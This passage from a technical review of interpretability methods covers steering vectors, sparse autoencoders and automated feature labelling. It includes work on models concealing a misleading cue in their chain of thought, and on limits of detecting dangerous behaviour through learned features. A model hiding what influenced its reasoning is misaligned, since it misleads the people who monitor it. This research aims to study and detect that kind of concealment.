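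In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) measure the problem by comparing the effect of each trained direction with the effect of copying the whole activation. To a first approximation, the effects of orthogonal parts add up to the effect of the whole. In the three-unit network, the diagonal adds 4 to the output, the third unit adds 4, and the other diagonal, (0.71, −0.71, 0), subtracts 4, for a total of 4. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the combined effect of the other parts is in the opposite direction.

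Trained directions often have a larger effect than the whole activation. The DAS direction for sentiment that Tigges and colleagues trained scored 109.8% at its best layer, where the whole activation scores 100%. Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute most of this excess to the training objective, which usually keeps rewarding a larger effect. They tested fourteen models at the last activation before the output, and most of the excess disappeared when they instead trained DAS to match the effect of changing the input. Most losses for steering vectors also reward a larger effect, so a strong effect is not evidence that a vector is closer to the model's own representation.

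### Input reading is not unique either

Different texts and calculations can produce different vectors that steer alike even in input reading, which doesn't select vectors for their effect. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) gives a general argument for why different vectors can have the same effect. Let the matrix J describe how small changes to an activation change the logits. If Jv₀ = 0, then J(v + v₀) = Jv, so v and v + v₀ have the same effect and we can't tell them apart by testing the output.

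Their evidence that such inert directions are common is less convincing. They estimated the number of inert directions from how little activations vary along most directions, which doesn't measure how little the output depends on them. Adding random orthogonal vectors barely changed classifier scores for traits such as politeness, but it did change the logits. In Qwen2.5-3B, steering towards truthfulness moved the logits by a distance of 113, and adding an orthogonal vector of equal length moved them by another 118. Mean differences and principal components also scored alike despite cosines between −0.54 and 0.32, but two vectors can score alike because neither has much effect, and comparing them with each other doesn't rule that out.

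Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) compared two mean differences and two optimised vectors in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. Their prompts contained a cue pointing to a wrong answer, such as the supposed opinion of a Stanford professor. The vectors were meant to make the model mention this cue in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, all four vectors made Gemma-3 12B mention the cue more often, by 24 to 28 percentage points.

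The researchers compared the directions on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. In all three models they tested, the optimised vectors had cosines of at most 0.04 with the mean differences, while two random directions would typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The two mean differences had a cosine of 0.80 with each other in Gemma-3 12B but −0.01 in Qwen-3.5 9B. However, steering had little effect on GPQA, so the vectors may have similar effects there mainly because none of them does much. In Gemma-3 12B, steering with a mean difference raised mentions of the professor by only 6 points, within the margin of error.

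In the study's one example with a larger effect, a vector built from the reasoning tasks of another benchmark, BBH, also worked on MMLU, although its cosine with the MMLU vector was 0.04. But the researchers added the two vectors at different layers, 3 and 10, and the layers in between may turn one into something like the other. Braun's comparison of prompt templates is cleaner evidence because it used a single layer. Some of its vectors were almost at right angles to each other but about equally unreliable.

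The texts, layer and token position fully determine the mean difference. Output optimisation, however, can return different vectors even from the same data, depending on where training starts and stops.

### Testing whether a vector is the model's own

The easiest test of an optimised vector is whether it works on new prompts. This catches vectors that encode only one sentence or one pair of facts, but more than one direction can pass it. When Nguyen and colleagues applied vectors to datasets other than the ones they came from, the effect depended almost entirely on the target dataset. It had a correlation of 0.97 with the effect of the target dataset's own vector, but only 0.22 with the transferred vector's effect on its original dataset.

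Side effects are more informative when one compares vectors at strengths that change the concept equally. A vector with a cosine of 0.035 to the direction that matters has 99.9% of its squared length in other directions, where it can only have other effects. Some side effects could be mistaken for the intended one, so they need checking. Nguyen and colleagues asked whether steering had only made the model attend more to the cue. On MMLU, steering raised the share of cases in which Gemma-3 12B chose the cued answer from 32% to 35%, while the share of these answers that concealed the cue fell from 31% to 5%. Steering therefore did more than make the model follow the cue more often. Accuracy also fell by 7 points.

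Detection on new texts requires no intervention. If the model uses a direction for code, its activations should have a larger component along that direction when it writes an ordinary program. Ablation removes this component to test whether the behaviour weakens where it would normally occur. If 800 vectors share a direction equally, removing one would remove only about 1/800 of the signal along that direction. Even if ablation has no effect, the model may still use the direction, because other components may take over.

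The three-unit network is small enough to run these tests by hand. The table starts from x = 1, where the output is 1.

| Direction | Varies with the input | Output after adding it once | Output after patching from x = 5 | Output after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First unit | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second unit | no | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Third unit | yes | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Diagonal of the first two | yes | 2.41 | 5 | 0 |
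| Gradient of the output, (0, 0.89, 0.45) | yes | 3.24 | 5 | 0 |

The second unit steers better than the third but fails both the detection and ablation tests. The gradient, which output optimisation would find, steers best and gets most of its effect from the inactive second unit, yet it passes every test, as does the diagonal. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that this network's hidden layer can be rotated so that the diagonal takes over the third unit's role, which makes it arbitrary to call either of them the real one.

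A language model allows fewer such rotations because it consists of separate components, and copying a whole component shows what it normally contributes. If the first two units formed a component, copying both would leave the output at 1, while copying only their diagonal would raise it to 5. The same mismatch occurred in the feed-forward layer of GPT-2 small, where copying the whole activation had an effect of −8% and copying only the trained direction had an effect of 46.7%.

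## Sparse autoencoders and features learned without labels

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a set of directions, called a dictionary, all at once, and researchers hope that many of these directions represent concepts. That hope depends on a hypothesis about how models fit many concepts into one activation.

### More features than dimensions

A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, and a language model probably represents far more concepts than its activations have dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks can get round this limit by giving features (properties of the input, whether or not people have a name for them) directions that partly overlap. This is called superposition, and it works as long as few features are active at once.

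Take three features in two dimensions, with directions of length 1 that lie 120° apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

The dot product of any two of the three directions is −0.5. If only the first feature is active, with size 2, the activation is (2, 0), and its dot products with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1. A ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with 0, turns these into 2, 0 and 0. These are the correct sizes of all three features, although the activation has only two dimensions.

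If the first two features are both active with size 2, the activation is (1, 1.73) and the readings are 1, 1 and 0, so the right features are detected but at half their size. If the first feature stays at size 2 and the second has only size 1, the second's reading drops to 0. When all three are active with equal size, they cancel out and every reading is 0.

How often this happens depends on how rare the features are. If each is active on 1% of tokens, independently of the others, only about 1% of the tokens with any active feature have more than one. If each is active on half of all tokens, the share is 57%.

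Elhage and colleagues found this dependence in networks that had to store five features in two numbers. When the features were active most of the time, a network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. The networks read the features out much as in the triangle example, but with a trainable offset before the ReLU, as *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) explains. A slightly negative offset suppresses small false readings.

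Large models have much more room for features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. But Elhage and colleagues used artificial data and tiny networks in their experiments, and they say it is very unclear how far their findings apply to real networks.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

If activations are sums of a few directions from a large set, it may be possible to recover the set from the activations alone. An SAE attempts this with two layers. The encoder turns an activation h into a code z, with one number for each feature in the dictionary:

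z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc).

The decoder rebuilds the activation from the code:

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

Each feature has a row in W_enc, which detects it, and a column in W_dec, which is its direction in activation space. In the brain research terms introduced earlier, the row is a filter and the column is a pattern. Researchers usually steer the model with the column.

Training adjusts both layers to reduce the average of

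‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the numbers in the code, multiplied by a constant λ. This term favours codes with few active features. Without the second term, a dictionary with more features than dimensions could reconstruct the activations perfectly in countless ways, most of them meaningless.

The SAE could lower the penalty just by making the code tiny and the decoder columns very long. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) prevents this by resetting every column to length 1 after each training step.

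A second problem is shrinkage. Suppose an activation contains a single feature with a true size of 2, and λ is 0.4. The loss for a code z is then

(2 − z)² + 0.4z,

which is lowest at z = 1.8. The correct code of 2 has a loss of 0.80, while 1.8 has a loss of 0.04 + 0.72 = 0.76. Every feature loses the same 0.2 when it occurs alone, so one of size 0.5 shrinks by 40% and one below 0.2 vanishes. A smaller λ reduces the shrinkage but lets more features into the code. Google DeepMind (2024) describes this as a struggle between detecting which features are present and estimating how strong they are.

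Newer variants separate choosing which features are active from estimating their sizes. A TopK SAE keeps the K largest numbers in the code and sets the rest to zero. It needs no penalty on size, so a feature of size 2 can stay at 2 instead of being shrunk. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens, so a complicated token can use more features than a simple one.

JumpReLU gives each feature its own threshold and sets values below it to 0. With a threshold of 0.5, a value of 0.3 becomes 0 and a value of 2 stays at 2. The penalty is λ times the number of active features, whatever their sizes. Including a feature of size a reduces the error by a², so with λ = 0.4, including it lowers the total loss if a is above 0.63, and the best value for the feature is then exactly a. The number of active features changes in jumps as the threshold moves, so training has to approximate the gradient.

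### Dictionaries for large models

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) showed that the method works on a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model and found features for famous people, cities, security flaws in code, deception and sycophancy. Many features responded to the same concept in several languages. Some also responded to images, although the SAEs were trained only on text.

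The best-known feature represents the Golden Gate Bridge. Almost all of its strongest activations were on mentions of the bridge, while weaker ones included other bridges and monuments. For this feature and three others, Claude 3 Opus rated how well about 1,000 activating texts matched the proposed meaning, and the strongest activations all matched well. The researchers chose these four features for their clear meanings, so the ratings don't show how clear a typical feature is. They also warn against reading too much into a feature for deception, because a model can represent the concept of lying without lying itself.

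In the largest dictionary, 65% of the 34 million features stayed inactive on a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving about 12 million in use. Researchers call the inactive ones dead features, and later training methods have reduced their number. Alibaba's Qwen team reports a negligible number in almost all the SAEs it released with *Qwen-Scope* (2026).

Most researchers now download SAEs instead of training their own. The table compares three public suites with the Claude dictionaries.

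| Dictionaries | Language models | Features per dictionary | Active features per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet | 1, 4 and 34 million | under 300 |
| Gemma Scope, 2024 | Gemma 2 | 16,000 to 1 million | 38 to 118 in seven examples |
| Gemma Scope 2, 2025 | Gemma 3, 270 million to 27 billion parameters | 16,000 to 1 million | 10 to 150 (targets) |
| Qwen-Scope, 2026 | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, 1.7 to 35 billion parameters | 32,000 to 128,000 | 50 or 100 |

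Training the SAEs in these suites takes far more data than the few hundred texts used to compute a mean difference. The first Gemma Scope used 4 billion tokens for each of its smallest dictionaries and 16 billion for the largest, according to *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026). The whole suite took about 15% as much compute as training Gemma 2 9B. For Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters, because every layer of every model needs its own SAEs.

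The reconstructions are still incomplete. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists seven Gemma Scope dictionaries for the 2-billion-parameter model, which leave between 12% and 24% of the variance in the activations unexplained. At layer 6, doubling the number of active features from 38 to 76 reduced the unexplained share from 23% to 19%. At layer 12, quadrupling the total number of features while keeping about 40 active reduced it from 24% to 21%.

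*Qwen-Scope* illustrates how developers use SAEs today. In one example, a Qwen3 model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. The team ranked the active features by strength, found one for Chinese text, and suppressed it. The answer then stayed in English. Activating another feature changed a story from modern to classical Chinese. These are two selected examples, so they don't show how often such edits succeed.

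The team also uses features to compare benchmarks. If two sets of test questions activate mostly the same features, they probably test similar abilities, and researchers can detect this overlap without running many models on both sets. Other applications include classifying toxic text and discouraging unwanted switches between languages during fine-tuning.

### Splitting and absorption

A larger dictionary can replace a general feature with several specific ones, which is called feature splitting. For example, a small dictionary may have one feature for animals, while a larger one has separate features for dogs, cats and horses and none for animals in general. The choice of dictionary size is therefore part of how the concept is defined, much as the choice of texts is in input reading.

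Feature absorption is harder to notice. Suppose that the activation for every token about a dog is the sum of an "animal" direction and a "dog" direction, which are at right angles and each have size 1. A dictionary with both directions needs two active features, so ‖z‖₁ is 2. If the SAE replaces the "dog" direction with the diagonal between the two, a single feature of size 1.41 rebuilds the same activation, which lowers both ‖z‖₁ and the number of active features.

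The loss is therefore lower for the second dictionary. Its "animal" feature is active on cats and horses but not on dogs, because the "dog" feature has absorbed that part of its function. Someone who looks only at texts that activate the "animal" feature will find animals every time and not notice that a detector built on this feature would miss every dog.

Matryoshka SAEs, named after the Russian nesting dolls, reduce absorption by dividing the dictionary into groups. The SAE has to rebuild the activation from the first group alone, then from the first two together, and so on. The first group might contain 512 of 16,384 features. With so few features, a general "animal" feature helps more with rebuilding activations than a "dog" feature does, and it has to be active on text about dogs because the first group must rebuild those activations too. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) gives this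 as the reason the method reduces absorption. Gemma Scope 2 uses the method, but McDougall and colleagues still list whether it helps with splitting as an open question.

A dictionary may also lack a concept because the concept is rare. Leaving out a feature of size 2 adds 4 to the squared error whenever the feature occurs. This raises the average loss by 0.004 if the feature occurs once in 1,000 tokens, but by only 0.000004 if it occurs once in a million. In the second case, the dictionary entry reduces the loss more if it represents something more common. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that SAEs completely miss some features that wider SAEs capture.

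The concept can also lie in the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, or have a shape that no single direction can capture, such as the ring formed by the days of the week. So a researcher who finds no feature for honesty can't conclude that the model has no representation of honesty. A labelled dataset would at least guarantee a mean difference to test.

### Trained dictionaries against random ones

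Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so researchers usually judge SAEs by indirect measures, such as how well an SAE rebuilds the model's activations. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (February 2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested whether good scores on these measures mean that an SAE has found the right features.

The first test used artificial activations made from 3,200 features, each a random direction in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. The most common features occurred in about one example in 16 and the rarest in one in 300,000. Each SAE was set to the correct number of features and the correct average number of active ones, which nobody can do for a real model.

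TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs all explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the true features and the other three only 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. When the researchers made every feature equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while the other three recovered almost none and still explained about 67% of the variance.

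The features are crowded together in this space. Random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.1 with each other, so 20 active features of size 1 together shift the reading of any other feature by about 0.45. Dozens of inactive features would then look as strong as an active one. Crowding may be less of a problem in a real residual stream, which has thousands of dimensions, but the researchers expect correlations between real features to make recovery harder. TopK succeeded with equally common features, so crowding alone did not make recovery impossible. The other three failed, which shows that an SAE can rebuild activations fairly well from the wrong directions.

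The second test used real activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions. One had a fixed random decoder, and another had a fixed random encoder. In the third, the decoder could learn, but each column had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

The evaluation used three measures besides explained variance: interpretability, sparse probing and causal editing. For interpretability, GPT-4o-mini described a feature from texts that activated it, and a second copy used the description to predict which other texts would activate it. Sparse probing picked the single feature that best separated examples of a concept from other texts, and measured its accuracy as a classifier. Causal editing tested whether swapping parts of the autoencoder's code could change one fact without changing related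 ones, for example by making the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French.

The best baseline on each measure came close to the fully trained SAE, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. However, the results for BatchTopK show that no single baseline achieved all three scores.

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
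|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Guessing scores 0.5 on sparse probing. An edit that does nothing would also score about 0.5 on causal editing, because that score averages how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. The fixed decoder's score of 0.55 is therefore poor, and only the version with a partly trained decoder matched the full SAE.

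That version was only partly random. A column with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that start. By chance, two directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. Training could therefore turn each column substantially towards a useful direction, and the encoder was unrestricted. When the researchers tightened the limit to 0.95, which allows a cosine of at most 0.31 with a perpendicular direction, the causal-editing score fell only to 0.68.

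Full training does help somewhat. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance than the baselines in all 30 comparisons. They were significantly better at sparse probing in 21 comparisons and at causal editing in 20, with three training runs of each kind.

The results for the fixed encoder show another problem with sparse probing, which is that with more than 70,000 features to choose from, some will match almost any concept by chance. Each of the encoder's features responds to a random direction, yet the best one for a concept still classified 64% of examples correctly. A convincing label and a good probing score are therefore weak evidence that the model uses a feature. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the measures, not of SAEs themselves, and recommend that new architectures be required to beat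 the same baselines.

### Whether the same features come back

If an SAE discovers features that exist in the model, a second SAE should find them again. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026), Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues tested how the amount of training data affects this. They trained SAEs of four architectures on activations from Gemma-2-2B, Pythia-160M and Qwen3-8B, using 5, 25 or 50 million tokens, and compared each with an SAE trained on 500 million.

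They paired the features of two SAEs one to one, once by their encoder rows and once by decoder columns. A feature counted as strictly matched if it had the same partner in both pairings and both cosine similarities exceeded 0.7. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-2B.

| Training tokens | BatchTopK, same partner | BatchTopK, strict match | ReLU, same partner | ReLU, strict match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
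| 5 million | 67% | 2% | 76% | 28% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% | 83% | 41% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% | 85% | 47% |

With 5 million training tokens, reconstruction was already close to that of the SAE trained on 500 million, and with 25 million it was closer still. Other measures varied without a clear trend, and SAEs trained on less data often had less absorption. Hardly any of the small dictionary's BatchTopK features passed the strict test, although it would look nearly as good as the large one on these scores alone.

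If a feature has the same partner under both pairings but the cosines are moderate, this is weak evidence that the two respond to the same thing. In one such pair, the feature from the small SAE responded to medical words, while its partner in the large SAE responded to mathematical expressions, code and lists. In a pair with cosines above 0.8, both features responded to comparatives such as "more" followed by "than".

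The true reproducibility may be lower than these figures. In two of Ghosh and colleagues' three example pairs, both features have the same index number. This would almost never happen by chance among thousands of features, so the SAEs probably started from the same random weights. Korznikov and colleagues found that decoder columns stay close to their starting directions early in training, so some of the agreement could come from those shared weights. Comparing two SAEs trained on 500 million tokens from different starting weights would show the most agreement to expect.

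Paulo and Belrose, cited by Ghosh and colleagues, found that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting weights learn substantially different features. A later study by Gerasimov and colleagues found, however, that the features that change from run to run contribute little to reconstruction and lie in small subspaces that recur across runs. SAEs may therefore reliably find the same plane in activation space but learn different directions within it. A vector used as a concept operator can thus depend partly on the SAE's starting weights, even if the subspace it lies in is a real property of the model.

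The quality of a dictionary depends on which tokens it is trained on, as well as how many. Ghosh and colleagues compared a random selection of activations with one chosen to be as varied as possible. The varied selection gave features with better interpretability scores in 79% of comparisons, but the random selection preserved reconstruction better. The best selection therefore depends on what the dictionary is for.

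### The case for discovering unknown concepts

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in 2025 that it would give SAE research lower priority, after simpler methods did better on practical tasks. It still released Gemma Scope 2 later that year. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the results were disappointing because SAEs were used for the wrong task. In their view, SAEs are good at finding concepts that nobody thought to look for, though they may be poor at acting on concepts a researcher can already name.

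Kantamneni and colleagues got disappointing results when they used SAEs to detect known concepts in 113 classification tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used the SAE's code did no better than classifiers that used the original activations, even with few examples or noisy labels. Peng and colleagues find this unsurprising, because the SAE calculates its code from the activation and loses information in the process. AxBench reports similar results for detection and steering. In both studies the researchers supplied the concepts, which removes the main reason to use an unsupervised method.

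SAEs can also be used to generate hypotheses. Movva and colleagues wanted to know what makes people click on news headlines. They trained an SAE on vectors that each summarise a whole text, selected the features that best predicted clicks, and had a language model describe them. Each description became a hypothesis, for example that headlines about a certain topic get more clicks. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model, topic modelling or using the original vectors, and human raters found them more helpful.

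A second example is how a model writes rhymes. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", a Claude model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues, who used a close relative of the SAE, found that a feature for "rabbit" was active before the second line began. Interventions confirmed that the model had planned its rhyme in advance. A researcher could have used a probe to test for "rabbit", but only after guessing that the word was worth testing.

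Unreliable features are also less of a problem for discovery than for detection. If an SAE feature suggests that headlines about protests attract readers, researchers can test this by labelling which headlines are about protests, without using the feature. The test works even if the feature missed half of those headlines because of absorption, whereas missing half would make the feature a poor detector.

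This answers part of the criticism from the sanity checks, since a feature that is not the model's own can still suggest a useful hypothesis. It is a weaker answer when the aim is to find out what the model represents, because the claim is then about the feature itself and needs tests like those Lindsey and colleagues ran. Checking also catches only false hypotheses. An SAE produces no hypothesis about a concept missing from its dictionary, so finding no sign of a dangerous behaviour among its features offers little reassurance.

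Peng and colleagues acknowledge two objections. Some researchers think the most important problems, such as steering, involve known concepts, which would make success at discovery less important. Others think the distinction is too sharp, because SAEs may yet become competitive on known concepts. Some recent results support this view, and choosing the right feature from the dictionary makes a large difference.

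The frozen baselines of Korznikov and colleagues would be a useful further test of the argument. If an SAE with a random decoder generated equally good hypotheses about headlines, the benefit would come from searching a large set of sparse features, not from learning the right directions.

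## Matching a learned feature to a concept

The features of a trained SAE are identified by number, without labels. A feature becomes a concept operator only once someone has worked out which concept it represents. Researchers do this by reading the texts that activate the feature, having a language model write and test a label, comparing the feature's activations with the labels of already labelled texts, or increasing its activation and observing the model's output.

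Reading texts and writing labels for the features requires no labelled data. Comparing features with labelled texts requires labels, as input reading does, and watching the output requires output scores, as output optimisation does. In the last two cases, only learning the dictionary is unsupervised.

### Labels from activating texts

The simplest approach is to run a large sample of text through the model and read the passages where the feature is most active. A person can do this for a few dozen features, but not for millions.

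Paulo, Mallen and colleagues automated the procedure in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024). They recorded feature activations in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on 10 million tokens of text. For each feature, they gave 40 excerpts of 32 tokens to Llama 3.1 70B, marked the activating tokens, listed their activation strengths, and asked for a short description. One feature was active on phrases such as "circle back" and "forced to retreat". The 70B model described it as words for directional movement, often a return or reversal. They estimated that labelling a million features this way would cost $200.

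The choice of excerpts affects the label. Labels based on only the strongest activations were concise but didn't cover the weaker ones, while labels based on excerpts from the whole range covered more but were sometimes too broad to be informative. The Golden Gate Bridge feature from the previous section could get either kind of label, because its weaker activations included other bridges and monuments.

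### Testing a label

Simulation, an older test, measures the correlation between the feature's real activations and those a language model predicts for every token from the label. Paulo and colleagues use tests that take less compute, in which the model predicts only whether the feature is active. In detection, the model reads the label and decides which excerpts activate the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in each excerpt are highlighted, and the model decides whether the highlighting correctly marks where the feature is active.

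Fuzzing and detection reveal different mistakes in a label. Suppose a feature is active on the word "party", but only in contracts. The label "the word 'party'" would score well in fuzzing because it identifies the right token, but worse in detection because the model would also predict that the feature is active in text about birthday parties. When people rated 81 labels, their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores.

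When a feature's label gets a low score, the feature may have no clear meaning or the label may be bad. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) avoids this ambiguity by judging the activating texts without a label, for instance by asking a model to spot the one text that does not belong. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) keeps the labels but has an AI agent write, refine and rank several hypotheses for each feature.

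None of these tests measures the feature's effect on the output. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words about reputation, although the texts that activate it have no simple description. Its detection score was 0.6, barely above guessing. They therefore also raised features and had a language model label each one from the resulting text. They scored each label by how much adding this text to a language model's input raised the label's probability. These scores had a slight negative correlation with the fuzzing scores of the ordinary labels, which are based on activating texts, so a feature with a good ordinary label is not especially likely to have a clear effect on the output.

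### Searching with labelled texts

A researcher who already has a concept in mind can search the dictionary for a matching feature. They collect texts with and without the concept, then rank the features by a statistic such as the difference in average activation between the two sets.

*Steering LLMs?* used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". The researchers predicted that a post had a given tag when the share of its tokens on which a feature was active exceeded a threshold. They kept the 50 best matches between features and tags, using a score that combines the share of predictions that were correct with the share of tagged posts that were identified.

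In Gemma 2 9B, features matched to tags from several of the sites steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, the steering benchmark. They did much better than random features with automated labels from Neuronpedia, a public database. The simple tags may be easier targets than the Neuronpedia labels, since prompting also scored higher with them. But steering nearly matched prompting in how well the text expressed the concept, and easier targets alone would not explain the smaller gap.

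One could calculate a mean difference for baseball directly from the same labelled posts. Using the SAE instead restricts the answer to one of the directions it learned from general text.

### Input features and output features

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that steering with SAEs had seemed to work poorly because researchers chose features by the texts that activated them. They define two scores for each feature, both based on a list of tokens. To get the list, they treat the feature's decoder column as the model's final activation, convert it into a logit for each token, and take the 20 tokens with the highest logits. For one feature, the list begins with variants of "hair".

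The input score measures whether the feature is active on the tokens in its own list. The researchers take between 20 and 100 sentences that strongly activate the feature and pick the most activating token in each. Then

S_in = share of these tokens that are in L.

The output score measures whether raising the feature makes the model produce tokens from the list. The researchers give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raise the feature by ten times the largest activation of any feature. They take the token from L that now ranks highest among the predictions and calculate

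P = (1 − r/|V|) · p,

where r is its rank, p its probability and |V| the size of the vocabulary. The output score S_out is P with steering minus P without it. Gemma 2 has about 256,000 tokens in its vocabulary, so even a token at rank 1,000 has a factor of 0.996. In practice, S_out is close to the probability that the steered model gives to the most likely token in the list.

Arad and colleagues calculated both scores for 100 random features per layer of Gemma 2, which gave 2,600 features in the 2B model and 4,200 in the 9B. In the first half of the layers, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern was reversed. In the layers between, both scores were low. Only a few features scored high on both, and about 60% of all features had an output score below 0.01.

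A feature from layer 8 was active on the word "primary", with an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. When the researchers raised it strongly, the model repeated "school", as it might after the word "primary". The "hair" feature, from layer 22, had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Raising it moderately produced a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair. Features that score high on both can still fail to produce the intended concept, as when one for "contact" made the model write "lenses".

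To measure the steering gain, the researchers first counted how many tokens from L appeared in short continuations. The average was 0.5–0.6 for all features and 1.1–1.4 for those with an output score of at least 0.9. Some of this gain results from the method, because the output score and the count use the same 20 tokens.

AxBench is a more independent test because a language model rates the steered text. Arad and colleagues used 1,000 concept-feature pairs from two layers of the 9B chat model and dropped features whose output score was below a minimum.

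| Minimum output score | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

They report a two- to threefold improvement over AxBench's published scores of 0.191 and 0.140. But their own unfiltered run already scored higher than AxBench's, possibly because the instructions differed or the judge's scores vary. Compared with that run, the filter improved the score by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31.

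When the filter removes a feature, it also removes that feature's concept, so the higher averages cover fewer concepts. They show that the output score identifies features that steer well, but not that every concept has such a feature.

*Steering LLMs?* also used the output score as a filter, with a minimum of 0.001, and found that removing the filter made only a modest difference. This is consistent with the results of Arad and colleagues, whose gains at that threshold were small.

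The output score needs no labelled texts, but it works only for concepts that a few tokens can express, such as "hair" but probably not honesty. Calculating the score takes about six seconds per feature on one graphics processor, which is 27 hours for a dictionary of 16,384 features and would be more than two months for a million.

### Effects that the activating texts do not predict

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) found that the texts that activate a feature can be a poor guide to the feature's effects. The researchers tested 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias and political views. They looked for effects at steering strengths between −5 and 5 because this range left the model's general knowledge mostly intact.

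One feature was active on discussions of gender bias and was labelled as awareness of bias. Increasing it from −5 to 5 made the model's answers more biased, raising its gender bias score by 10%. This also raised the age bias score by 13%, although the feature is not necessarily active on texts about age. Another feature, for opposition to abortion, increased anti-abortion answers by 50%, as expected, but also increased anti-immigration answers by 22%. A feature specifically about immigration increased them by only 4%.

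Some features had the effects their labels suggested. Features for neutrality and for multiple perspectives tended to reduce bias in all nine categories tested. The study covered only 29 hand-picked features out of millions, and its accuracy estimates were noisy, so it can't show how often a feature's effects differ from what its label suggests.

A label based on the texts that activate a feature describes only what the encoder row detects. The feature's effect on the model's output can differ from what the label suggests, because that effect depends on the decoder column and on how later layers process it.

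### Why a good statistic can select a feature with no effect

Labelled texts do not solve this problem. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) shows why with a small example. Suppose an activation contains two numbers that are always equal in ordinary text, and the output depends only on the second. A probe trained on the first number will predict the output perfectly in ordinary text. But raising the first number alone has no effect on the output, although the probe predicts that raising it by 1 would raise the output by 1.

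No statistic calculated from ordinary texts can show this, because the two numbers are always equal in those texts. Guo and colleagues prove that this limit holds in general for correlations, mean differences and probe weights whenever an intervention moves the activation in a direction that the recorded texts do not cover. The gradient of the output can show it. In the example the gradient is (0, 1), so the first number does not affect the output.

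The gradient also takes little compute, just one backward pass per prompt. Its dot product with a feature's decoder column estimates the effect of a small step in that feature's direction.

Guo and colleagues compared the approaches on GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B, using tasks such as naming capitals and simple arithmetic. When they set single features to zero, the gradient correctly predicted whether the right answer would become more or less probable in 91–97% of the cases where this had any effect, while a probe was right in 17–35%. The probe did worse than a coin flip partly because it read only the last token, where many of the features are never active. For those features it predicted no change, which counted as wrong.

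The gradient was also better at choosing features. It ranked the feature with the strongest steering effect first in 16 of 28 sets of candidates, compared with 3 for a statistical measure of feature importance and 1 for the size of the probe's weight. The pushes in this comparison were as large as the feature's highest recorded activation. At five times that size, the gradient's estimate was off by more than half for most features. The output score, which uses a very large push, could therefore serve as a second check on a shortlist.

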